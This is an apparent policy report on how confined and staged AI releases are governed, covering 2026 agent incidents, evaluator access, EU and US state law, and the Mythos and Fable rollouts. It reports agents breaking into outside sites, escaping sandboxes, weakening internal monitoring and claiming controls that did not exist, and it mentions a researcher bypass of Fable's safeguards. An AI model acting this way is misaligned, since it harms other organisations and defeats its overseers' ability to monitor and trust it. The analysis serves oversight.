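The number of known incidents has kept growing. By early October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations that its agents' unauthorised activity might have affected them. According to Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026), it was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data and still considered Hugging Face the most severe case. *AI agents are going rogue* (Tom's Guide) adds that Google and Meta also acknowledged unauthorised access by their models, which they traced to test environments wrongly left connected to the internet.

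Smaller organisations now face the same problem. On 20 October, about 40 agents in an experiment by the research company Trajectory Labs began probing the live website of Epoch AI, which studies AI progress. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian report, says the agents sought administrator credentials and private test logs. Trajectory Labs had given them an impossible task and told them never to stop. The company identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this. Epoch AI noticed the activity. Some agents returned to the real site even after the researchers moved the experiment to a local copy. As in the ExploitGym tests, an impossible task seems to have made the behaviour more likely.

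In November the software company WorkOS said an AI agent had taken customer records from an internal sales tool. According to Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026), a security researcher came forward and said the agent had escaped from their test environment. The first confirmed access was on 25 October, and WorkOS noticed five days later, when the agent retrieved records in bulk. WorkOS then removed public access to the tool. The claim that the intrusion was accidental rests on the researcher's account.

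### Who can look inside?

In 2022 Google planned to let selected academics, researchers and policymakers try its chatbot LaMDA 2, after thousands of its own employees had tested it. Deborah Raji, who studies AI auditing, objected that Google would control what it shared and which prompts people could use. She said in a comment quoted by Quartz that outsiders would get only "a skewed understanding of how the system works". Inviting more people would not have solved this, because Google would still have chosen them and limited their prompts.

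A confined product misses most of the tests that a public product gets beyond those its developer arranges. Users of a public product complain, competitors compare it with their own products, and journalists try to break it. The flattery in GPT-4o's April 2025 update became obvious within days, and Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards only after the model launched.

Outsiders discovered some of the 2026 incidents only because the agents had left traces on other people's websites. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* reports that independent researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on a dormant German wiki. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. Meta confirmed its model's intrusion only after the news site The Information had reported it. OpenAI's agents left no traces on outside websites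 when they weakened the company's internal monitoring, so the public depended on OpenAI to disclose it.

A developer can invite outside evaluators without releasing the model, but the terms of access can limit what they examine and publish. METR and Redwood Research, another research group, spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach. They saw more than a thousand full transcripts, so much text that they used AI agents for much of the analysis. OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were out of scope, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR stands by its findings but admits that, in making judgement calls while drafting, it took into account the risk that companies might stop inviting investigators.

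Anthropic had even more control over an assessment published on 20 October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on a report that Anthropic supplied. The company could veto publication, but it neither did so nor redacted anything. Under a newer arrangement, described in CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR staff received access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

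Giving outside reviewers deep access can lead to substantive disagreement with the developer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a separate assessment that used extensive non-public data, agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that these models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers of Anthropic's public report could hardly have reached that view with any confidence.

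Evaluators also give attackers another target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they obtained no sensitive information. A few evaluators also can't try as many things as the public would, no matter how good their access is.

### People who cannot opt out

A confined system may have few users and still affect many people. Amazon scrapped an internal recruiting tool in 2018 because it was biased against women. Recruiters use such a tool, but applicants have the most to lose from it. Someone who distrusts a public chatbot can usually stop using it, but applicants can't choose which software ranks them. Emergency patients can't choose a hospital by its sepsis alarm either, and may never learn that it has one.

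Employees are in a similar position if their employer requires them to use a system or take instructions from it. They may also be the first to see it fail. If the system is confidential, they can't freely warn customers or discuss problems with users elsewhere, so they need a safe way to report them. People affected by the system need to know it is in use and be able to reach someone who can overrule it.

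A dispute at OpenAI shows why outsiders may struggle to judge whether staff can speak safely. The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»*, a Russian report citing the Associated Press, says OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over their handling of confidential information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, wrote that OpenAI gave his communication with METR as the reason, although talking to METR was part of his job. OpenAI denies that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but has not given detailed reasons.

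### What withholding costs

Keeping a useful system confined also does harm, but this harm doesn't appear in incident reports. Suppose a clinical tool would prevent one death a year at each of 200 hospitals, and its developer keeps it at one hospital for two more years. The delay would result in 398 preventable deaths at the other 199 hospitals. Epic's sepsis model has had varying results, which is a reason to doubt that the tool would work equally well everywhere. Silent trials at other hospitals could test this during the delay.

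The accidental GitHub post is a small example of a benefit that confinement can prevent. If the model had followed its instructions, the training method it found would have stayed on OpenAI's Slack. Instead, other contestants built on it, including Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. OpenAI's model had also disproved a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős, and outside mathematicians might have found other uses for the model if they had had access to it.

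The downside of withholding a security tool depends on how soon attackers will have something similar. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach abilities comparable to those of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. If that happens soon, withholding a model gives defenders a limited period to find and repair weaknesses, and they may need the model's help to do it. Wide release would give attackers the same help at the same time. Programmes such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing try to avoid this by giving vetted defenders access first, but a small software firm or hospital may not be included.

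Withholding a model also leaves the advantage with the developer and the partners it chooses. A company can keep using its best model to build the next one while outsiders work with older versions. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to measure how much. If METR is right, the gap between the models Anthropic has and those everyone else can use may widen without any public launch. This was one of Apollo Research's concerns.

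### Narrow products and general models

Several of these concerns apply to any confined system. Others become serious only if the system is highly capable and general.

| Concern | Narrow product at one site | Highly capable general model |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Mostly a commercial loss, unless private data leaks too | The thief may gain dangerous abilities without safeguards |
| Misuse by insiders | Mostly limited to the product's task, such as unfairly ranking applicants | Can extend to tasks nobody planned |
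| The system's own actions | A wrong score does harm when someone acts on it | An agent may break into other organisations |
| Loss of outside scrutiny | Biases and errors may last longer | Dangerous abilities may also stay unknown |
| People without a choice | Applies fully to patients, applicants and staff | Applies to staff, and to outsiders whose systems an agent enters |
| Cost of withholding | Other sites lose the benefit | Defenders also lose help, and the developer gains power |

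A hospital's appointment assistant belongs in the right-hand column if it runs on a capable general model and can use the internet. If it can only choose among a few appointment types, most of those risks disappear, though the hospital would still need to check whether it gives some patients worse appointments than others.

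## Who is responsible when a system is used outside its original setting?

If a hospital's appointment assistant sends a patient to the wrong clinic, the hospital and the software company can usually work out whose mistake it was. Both know what the assistant is for, and their contract probably sets out who tests it, who supervises it and who pays for errors.

Four parties usually share responsibility for an AI system. The developer builds and tests it. The seller, often the same company, tells customers what it can do. The organisation that deploys it chooses the task and supervises the staff, and the user decides what to ask and whether to act on the answer. Each depends on the others for information. A hospital, for example, needs to tell the developer what kinds of patients it treats and learn from the developer about the training data and test results. This exchange can work as long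 as all four parties have the same use in mind. When a customer puts the system to a new use, the developer, who knows its weaknesses best, may never hear about it.

Laws assign responsibility in different ways. The European Union's AI Act bases most duties on what a system is for, and the EU's new Product Liability Directive lets people harmed by defective products claim compensation. Recent laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to the developers of the largest models, however customers use those models.

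### A stock tool that ranks the staff

Suppose a software firm sells shops a tool that forecasts hourly sales so that they can order the right amount of bread. One shop manager also uses the forecasts to judge her cashiers. She has the tool rank them by the difference between their sales and the forecast for their shift, and she gives the lowest-ranked cashiers fewer hours.

Nobody has tested the tool for this use. If its forecasts are 10% too high on Monday evenings, the shop throws away some bread. In the ranking, the same error makes everyone who works on Monday evenings look bad at selling.

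Under the AI Act, the software firm is the provider, because it developed the tool and sells it under its own name, and the shop is the deployer, because it uses the tool in its business. The firm states in its instructions, technical documents and advertising that the tool's intended purpose is forecasting sales. Sales forecasting is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the firm has few duties. Evaluating workers' performance is on the list, along with hiring, promotion and dismissal. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose little risk, such as those that do a narrow procedural task, but never a system that profiles people. Scoring cashiers on their work almost certainly counts as profiling.

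Under the current text of the AI Act, published by the European Commission in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. As a provider, the shop would have to assess and reduce the risks, write technical documentation, arrange for logs and human oversight, check that the system meets the Act's requirements, and register it in an EU database. As the deployer, it would also have to tell the cashiers before using the system on them. Few shops could do all this, so in practice the rule pushes them towards a tool whose maker designed and tested it for evaluating staff.

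The software firm is no longer the provider of the shop's version, but it has to help the shop carry out a provider's duties. Under the Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the AI Act, this help includes documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing. The firm is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn the tool into a high-risk system, and any well-advised firm will put that in its contract. A shop that ignored this term would have all of a provider's duties but no right under Article 25 to the information it needs to carry them out.

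The Act also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the intended purpose that one could expect from ordinary human behaviour. A manager who has sales figures for every cashier may well be tempted to compare them. But only providers of high-risk systems have to assess the risks of such misuse, so the maker of a stock tool does not. Assigning shifts according to workers' past behaviour is on the list of high-risk uses, so the maker of a tool that does this would have to consider that managers might also use it to choose whom to dismiss. The stock firm would become the provider of a high-risk system if it advertised its tool as a way to find weak sellers.

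The outcome is less clear if the manager takes only the forecasts from the tool and does the ranking in her own spreadsheet. The tool still only forecasts sales, and a simple spreadsheet formula may not count as AI. A court could find that she changed the tool's purpose, or that she drew unfair conclusions from a system that remained low-risk.

These duties do not yet apply to the shop. National Law Review reports that the Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for high-risk systems built into products. The Act also largely exempts systems already in service on the start date until their design changes significantly. A shop that starts ranking its cashiers before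 December 2027 might therefore avoid the provider's duties for years, and the cashiers would have to rely on data protection, employment and discrimination law.

### Testing before sale and monitoring after it

A firm that wanted to sell a staff-ranking tool openly would need evidence from real workplaces. Article 60 of the AI Act lets providers test stand-alone high-risk systems in real conditions before putting them on the market. The provider must write a test plan, get the national authority's approval and register the test. The test can last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more. Participants must normally give informed consent and can withdraw at any time. The provider must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's recommendations.

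In the shop, this would mean restoring any hours a cashier lost because of the ranking. Consent is weak protection, since a cashier may find it hard to refuse a manager who sets their shifts. The firm could reduce the risk by hiding the scores from managers during the test, as hospitals do in a silent trial.

Under Article 72 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on its performance after sale, for as long as it is in use. The provider must also report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, to the authorities, generally within 15 days. An unplanned major change to the system still requires a new assessment.

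Monitoring is easier when the provider knows its customers. A firm that supplies ten shops can call each one and ask whether the rankings seem fair. A firm that supplies ten thousand will probably depend on data the software sends back, which may show how often managers open the ranking but not what they do with it. A shop that has become the provider by changing the system's purpose has to monitor its own ranking, although it has little incentive to discover that the ranking is unfair.

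### Models without a single purpose

The manager could also paste the sales figures into a general-purpose chatbot and ask it to rank the cashiers. Article 25 expressly covers general-purpose systems, so on a strict reading a single prompt could make the shop the provider of a high-risk system. But if the developer advertises the chatbot for any office work, it is unclear whether she has changed its purpose. If that purpose already includes evaluating staff, the developer may be the high-risk provider. The developer can prohibit such uses in its terms, but the prohibition will be less convincing if its advertisements recommend the chatbot to personnel departments.

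*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that the purpose and risk class of general-purpose and agentic systems can be harder to determine. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. The final guidelines could settle some common cases, but only courts can give a binding interpretation.

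The Act partly avoids the problem by placing separate duties on whoever provides the underlying model, whatever its eventual use. These duties include documenting the model and informing the companies that build on it. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* points out that the model and the finished system may have different providers, each with its own obligations.

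A company that modifies someone else's model can become a model provider too. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), this happens if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. A retailer that fine-tuned the model on its own records with 10²⁰ operations would have used one hundred-thousandth of that threshold.

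Regulators can apply this test fairly easily, but computing power is a poor measure of how much a modification changes the risk. Retraining an open model to stop refusing dangerous requests can take a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train it originally. Someone who did this would not become the model's provider under this test, even though they had removed the protection its developer relied on.

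The model duties also depend mostly on whether the developer has put the model on the market. The Act's recitals indicate that these duties do not apply to a model used only for internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights in the EU. After the Hugging Face breach, this exception looks too broad for the most capable models.

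### When software causes harm

The EU's Product Liability Directive gives injured people a general right to compensation, but the AI Act does not. The directive's new version (2024/2853) covers products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The new version explicitly treats software as a product, whether it comes inside a device or runs on the maker's servers.

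Under the Directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, so a maker can't always escape liability by specifying a narrower use in the manual. They must also consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. The maker of a system that keeps learning could hardly defend itself by blaming what the system learned from its users.

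Under the previous rules, from 1985, a maker could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. Suppose someone buys an insulin-dosing app in January 2027, and an update a year later makes it recommend too much insulin. Under the new Directive, the maker can't use that defence if the defect comes from software or updates within its control, or if it failed to supply an update needed for safety. Being able to send updates counts as control, and nearly every hosted AI product allows this. If another company substantially modifies the app without the maker's involvement and sells the result, that company is liable as the manufacturer.

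Claimants often can't see how a product works, so courts can order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

The Directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to private property and data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so it would not help a cashier who lost hours because of a bad ranking. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposal for separate AI liability rules, so claims based on carelessness still fall under each country's own law.

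It remains unclear how the Directive applies to chatbots. A developer can foresee that parents will ask a general chatbot for a child's dose of medicine. But under the recitals, information is not a product, so the content of an e-book, for instance, is excluded. A court could treat a wrong dose as bad information or as a defect in the software that produced it. Courts will also have to decide how much safety people are entitled to expect from a system that answers questions on almost any subject.

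The Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but it is unclear whether a company qualifies if it gives away a model's weights while selling hosted access to the same model. The company also arguably loses control over each copy once someone downloads it. If courts accept this argument, a developer could limit its later liability by giving up its ability to fix the product.

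### State laws for the largest developers

The American state laws depend much less on a system's purpose. California's SB 53 (California Legislature, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models*, 2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a large frontier developer as a frontier developer that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 use the same thresholds.

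All three laws concern catastrophic risk, the risk that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's or user's control. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives New York's threshold as 100 people, but the final text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) sets it at 50. These laws usually don't cover the maker of a sepsis alarm or a stock tool, or a company like Andon Labs that builds on other developers' models.

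| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with some duties starting in 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
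| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |

When a frontier developer of any size deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments. The California and New York texts define "deploy" as making the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A developer therefore deploys a model when it gives a few vetted customers access for their own work, but not when it gives METR access for an evaluation.

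This definition does not distinguish between fifty customers and fifty million. If a developer publishes its report for a restricted preview and opens the same model to everyone six months later, the two texts do not clearly require another report. They would require one if the developer had substantially modified the model, but each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides what counts as substantial. Removing a filter or connecting the model to a payment system could greatly change the risk without changing the model.

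Some duties depend on a developer's size. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, even if its newest model has no customers. The framework must cover how the company reviews risks before using a model extensively in-house, and the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The company must also send the state a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use every three months, unless it arranges another schedule. According to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), SB 315 also requires regular summaries.

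These rules partly fill the gap in the governance of internal use that Apollo Research described in 2025. Public scrutiny remains limited because California and New York exempt the summaries from their public-records laws. A quarterly summary also could not have warned officials in time about an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which lasted about three days.

Illinois' audit requirement, which also depends on size, will give outsiders more information because the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit. But the developer hires the auditor, whose main task is to check compliance with the law. The auditor could therefore report that a company followed its framework even if that framework was weak.

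Some duties depend on the model. Any frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report critical safety incidents, including those during internal use. The laws use training compute as a stand-in for capability, so they may miss a smaller model that has learned much of what a larger one can do.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. The attack on Hugging Face apparently killed or injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so it would count only if the agents had used deception to subvert OpenAI's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened a misbehaviour detector during ordinary coding work. That seems closer to the definition, but a company could still argue that catastrophic risk had not materially increased. Outsiders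 may not learn whether a company reported such an incident, because the states can keep the reports confidential and will publish only anonymised summaries.

The deadlines also depend on what the developer knows. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours can begin earlier, once the developer knows enough to support a reasonable belief that one occurred. If the incident met the definition, New York's wording would be more useful in a case like OpenAI's, where one team noticed warning signs weeks before others understood them.

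Employees may notice a problem before their company reports it. Under SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer may not punish staff who handle safety risks for reporting serious dangers to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. This protection does not cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR, so Tomek Korbak, who says OpenAI dismissed him over his communication with METR, might not be protected by this part of the law, though other employment laws could apply.

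### Will the state laws survive?

The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws without a new federal statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that a December 2025 executive order directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge these laws in court. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override conflicting state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws this way.

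Congress does have that power, but Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported on 2 December that there was still no comprehensive federal law. The original version of the main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states from adding duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote the bill, published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand. The full revised text was not yet available, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

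The three laws look safer than they did in the summer. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, though Trahan's Republican co-author had not accepted her changes. Even her version would leave room for dispute. If a federal law required more audits but allowed more time to report an incident, it would be unclear whether a state law with a 72-hour deadline was stricter.

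State laws about how companies use AI have had more trouble. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its broad AI Act of 2024 with a law based mainly on notices. EPIC said the new law removed many safety and testing requirements. The shop manager's cashiers would probably get less protection from American AI law than from the EU's high-risk rules, once those apply.

### A product confined to certain buyers

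A lawsuit can also confine a product that is already on sale. Clearview AI sells a face search engine built from billions of photographs it copied from websites. In 2020 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other groups sued it in Illinois, where a 2008 law requires companies to get people's consent before collecting their faceprints.

In the May 2022 settlement, Clearview admitted no wrongdoing but accepted a permanent nationwide ban on giving most private companies and individuals access to its face database. It also could not sell access to anyone in Illinois, including the police, for five years. It had to stop offering free trials to individual police officers without their employers' approval. Police elsewhere in the United States could remain customers, and Clearview could still sell businesses its matching software without the database.

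Clearview's settlement limits who can buy its product, which is fairly easy to check because a customer list shows whether a department store has an account. The settlement does much less to control what an approved police force searches for, and restricting buyers doesn't remove anyone's face from the database. Clearview had to offer Illinois residents a way to block their faces from search results, but the settlement gave people in most other states no such right. The five-year restrictions in Illinois will expire in 2027.

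The ACLU could sue Clearview because Illinois' biometric law allows private lawsuits. Under SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, only the state attorney general can sue for penalties. If the attorney general decides not to act, a civil liberties group can't use these laws to restrict a dangerous model as the ACLU restricted Clearview.

Clearview could also carry out the settlement because it ran the database itself and could close accounts. It could not have done so if it had published the database for download.

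### Which controls survive wider access?

Legal responsibility is of limited use if nobody can find out what a system did or stop it from doing it again. Developers become less able to do either as access widens.

| | One customer | Limited preview | General hosted access | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Developer or customer keeps them, depending on whose servers they use | Developer usually keeps them | Developer usually keeps them but can read only a small share | Only the person running a copy can keep them |
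| Identity checks | Customer knows its own staff | Developer checks each organisation | Often only an email address and a payment method | At most a check before download |
| Incident reports | Customer can call the developer | Known customers report, and the developer can ask questions | Anyone can report, so the developer must sort the reports | Anyone can report, but the developer may be unable to investigate |
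| Contract limits | Both sides negotiate them | Developer can also revoke access | Standard terms, enforced mainly by closing accounts | Licence terms that are hard to enforce |
| Recall | Developer can replace or disable the system, or require the customer to do so | Developer can withdraw it from everyone | Developer can withdraw it, but many people may depend on it | Developer can remove its own download page but not other people's copies |

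Logs make the other controls more useful because people handling an incident report or a lawsuit usually need to know what the system did. The logs have to be separate from the system's own account of its actions and stored where an agent can't change them, since agents have claimed controls that didn't exist and have weakened monitoring. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires providers and deployers to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. That is long enough to investigate most complaints, but a worker who learns a year later why she lost a promotion may find that the logs have been deleted.

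Contract limits on how a tool is used depend on detecting violations. A software firm that prohibits staff ranking but never sees how shops use its tool has mostly protected itself. If the firm hosts the tool, it could block cashiers' names from the tool's input, which would prevent the ranking more reliably than the contract would.

A hosted system is the easiest to recall. The AI Act's definition of a recall includes disabling a system, so nothing has to be returned. But an organisation that depends on a system needs another way to work when it is switched off. A hospital that replaced its appointment clerks with an AI assistant may find a recall more disruptive than the fault, and its managers will then be tempted to keep using the faulty version.

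When a model's weights are open, most of the responsibility falls on the people who run the copies. If the shop manager downloads an open model and uses it to rank her cashiers, she can still become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. The same article would then require her and the model's supplier to agree in writing on the information and help she will receive. It exempts most free and open-source components from this rule, but not general-purpose models. A developer would struggle to make such an agreement with someone whose name it does not know.

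## How do developers widen access in stages, and when is it justified?

In a staged release, the developer opens an AI system to a small group, watches what happens, and then decides whether to let in more people, wait or go back. The developer has good reason to look for faults while the system has few users, because recalling it gets harder as more people depend on it.

Suppose a company wants to offer its appointment assistant to 200 clinics and starts with ten. Those ten should resemble the other 190. If they all have young patients and enthusiastic managers, the company will learn little about how the assistant would perform elsewhere. It also has to decide what to measure, such as how often the assistant sends a patient to the wrong clinic and how often staff undo a booking.

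The trial is useful only if its result could change the company's plans. The company should therefore set the criterion for widening before the trial starts, because once it has hired a sales team it will find it easy to explain away a bad result. It might require good evidence that fewer than one booking in 1,000 goes wrong, which by the rule of three takes about 3,000 checked bookings without an error. Each clinic also needs to keep enough clerks to take over immediately if someone switches the assistant off.

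### What OpenAI learned from GPT-2

The usual example of this procedure is OpenAI's release of GPT-2 between February and November 2019. The smallest of the four versions had 124 million parameters and the largest 1.5 billion. OpenAI feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news or spam, and it used the months between releases to look for signs of such misuse.

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) describe the staged release of GPT-2 in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. People on public forums discussed misusing the model, but they showed little technical skill, and these discussions had declined by May. In tests by Cornell University researchers, readers found hand-picked news stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger versions the figure was about 75%, similar to real *New York Times*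 articles. The last increase in size therefore seemed to add less risk than the one before it, which was useful to know before the final release.

Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence had gaps, because watching forums reveals what amateurs are planning, but states and organised criminals don't discuss their plans there. Withholding the largest version also became less useful over time, because others could build their own. A group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could. OpenAI had largely failed to find out how far along such efforts were.

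Solaiman and colleagues list the findings that gave OpenAI confidence, but no threshold the results had to meet. They say that weighing harms against benefits before publication was difficult, and they call for better methods. If serious misuse had appeared in September, OpenAI could have withheld the largest model but could not have recalled the three it had already published.

### The releases of 2026

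In 2026, developers widened access in stages for models that could find and exploit weaknesses in software, and the US government began to influence who got access and when.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Change in access |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations get access |
| 2 June | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic announces about 150 more |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The public gets Fable; selected partners get Mythos |
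| 12 June | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic suspends both for everyone |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol | About 20 government-approved partners get access |
| 1 July | Claude Fable 5 | The public gets it back |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | The public gets access |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Selected organisations get access, with paying customers to follow within days |
| 30 September | Gemini 4 Argon | Google announces it with restricted initial access |

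### A head start for defenders

In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to organisations that build or maintain important software, rather than putting it on sale. This programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let them find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners and promises up to $100 million in usage credits.

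Mythos Preview was much more capable than its predecessor. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks in the same experiment. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the programmer Willison (2026) argues that the caution was justified, though he remarks that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to get attention. He was persuaded partly because people outside Anthropic had noticed a change. Maintainers of the Linux kernel and the download tool curl were suddenly receiving many AI-written bug reports that were correct.

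Anthropic also planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model before relying on them for a model like Mythos. This staging is sensible because a flaw in the safeguards does less harm when the model is less dangerous.

By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access.

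The results are good evidence that the model was useful to defenders, but weaker evidence that the programme could safely grow, because the announcement gives no figures on leaks, stolen logins or misuse among the first partners. Anthropic also said that checking, reporting and repairing flaws was now the slow part of the work. Adding partners helps less if they find flaws faster than anyone can fix them, and a long list of unrepaired flaws is itself worth stealing. Many of the new partners maintain software that other organisations rely on, which eases the problem because they can repair their own products.

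Competition also influenced the timing. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, and wanted defenders to be ready. One rival closed part of the gap sooner. On 26 June, 80 days after Glasswing began, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on one benchmark, ExploitBench, which tests attack skills. Withholding the model gave defenders some time to prepare, but nobody could know in advance how much.

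### A recall three days after launch

In its announcement of 2 June, Anthropic also wrote that no developer it knew of had safeguards robust enough for offering such cyber abilities to everyone. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public. The release is consistent with that statement because Fable's classifiers withhold most of those abilities from ordinary users. Anthropic says it doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before the launch.

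Thousands of hours of testing by Anthropic, outside specialists and government bodies supported the release. But the company did not say which result led it to conclude in early June that the safeguards were ready. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the decision rested on evidence rather than the wish to sell the model.

On the evening of Friday 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everybody. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter did not explain the security concern in any detail.

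The order followed Amazon's report that its researchers had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic tested the method and found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable had written code to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the method in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts ordinary programming more often. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

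Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and Fable returned on 1 July. By then, Anthropic had also promised to give the government earlier access to future models and provide staff to help test them. Evidence and negotiation therefore both contributed to the models' return, but the public record doesn't show which mattered more.

Anthropic disagrees that a narrow bypass justifies recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. It argues that every developer's safeguards have such gaps, so applying the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

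The complaint about process is convincing. Anthropic was judging its own product when it assessed how severe the bypass was, and the government could not know on the first day whether Amazon's method would lead to a broader one. A short suspension while experts checked would have been a defensible use of the power to reverse a release. It is harder to see why an order meant to deal with a bypass would leave Americans free to use it.

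The dispute would have been easier to settle if the company and the government had agreed before the launch on how serious a bypass must be to justify a recall. Anthropic and several partners began writing a scale for rating severity only afterwards.

### Twenty approved customers

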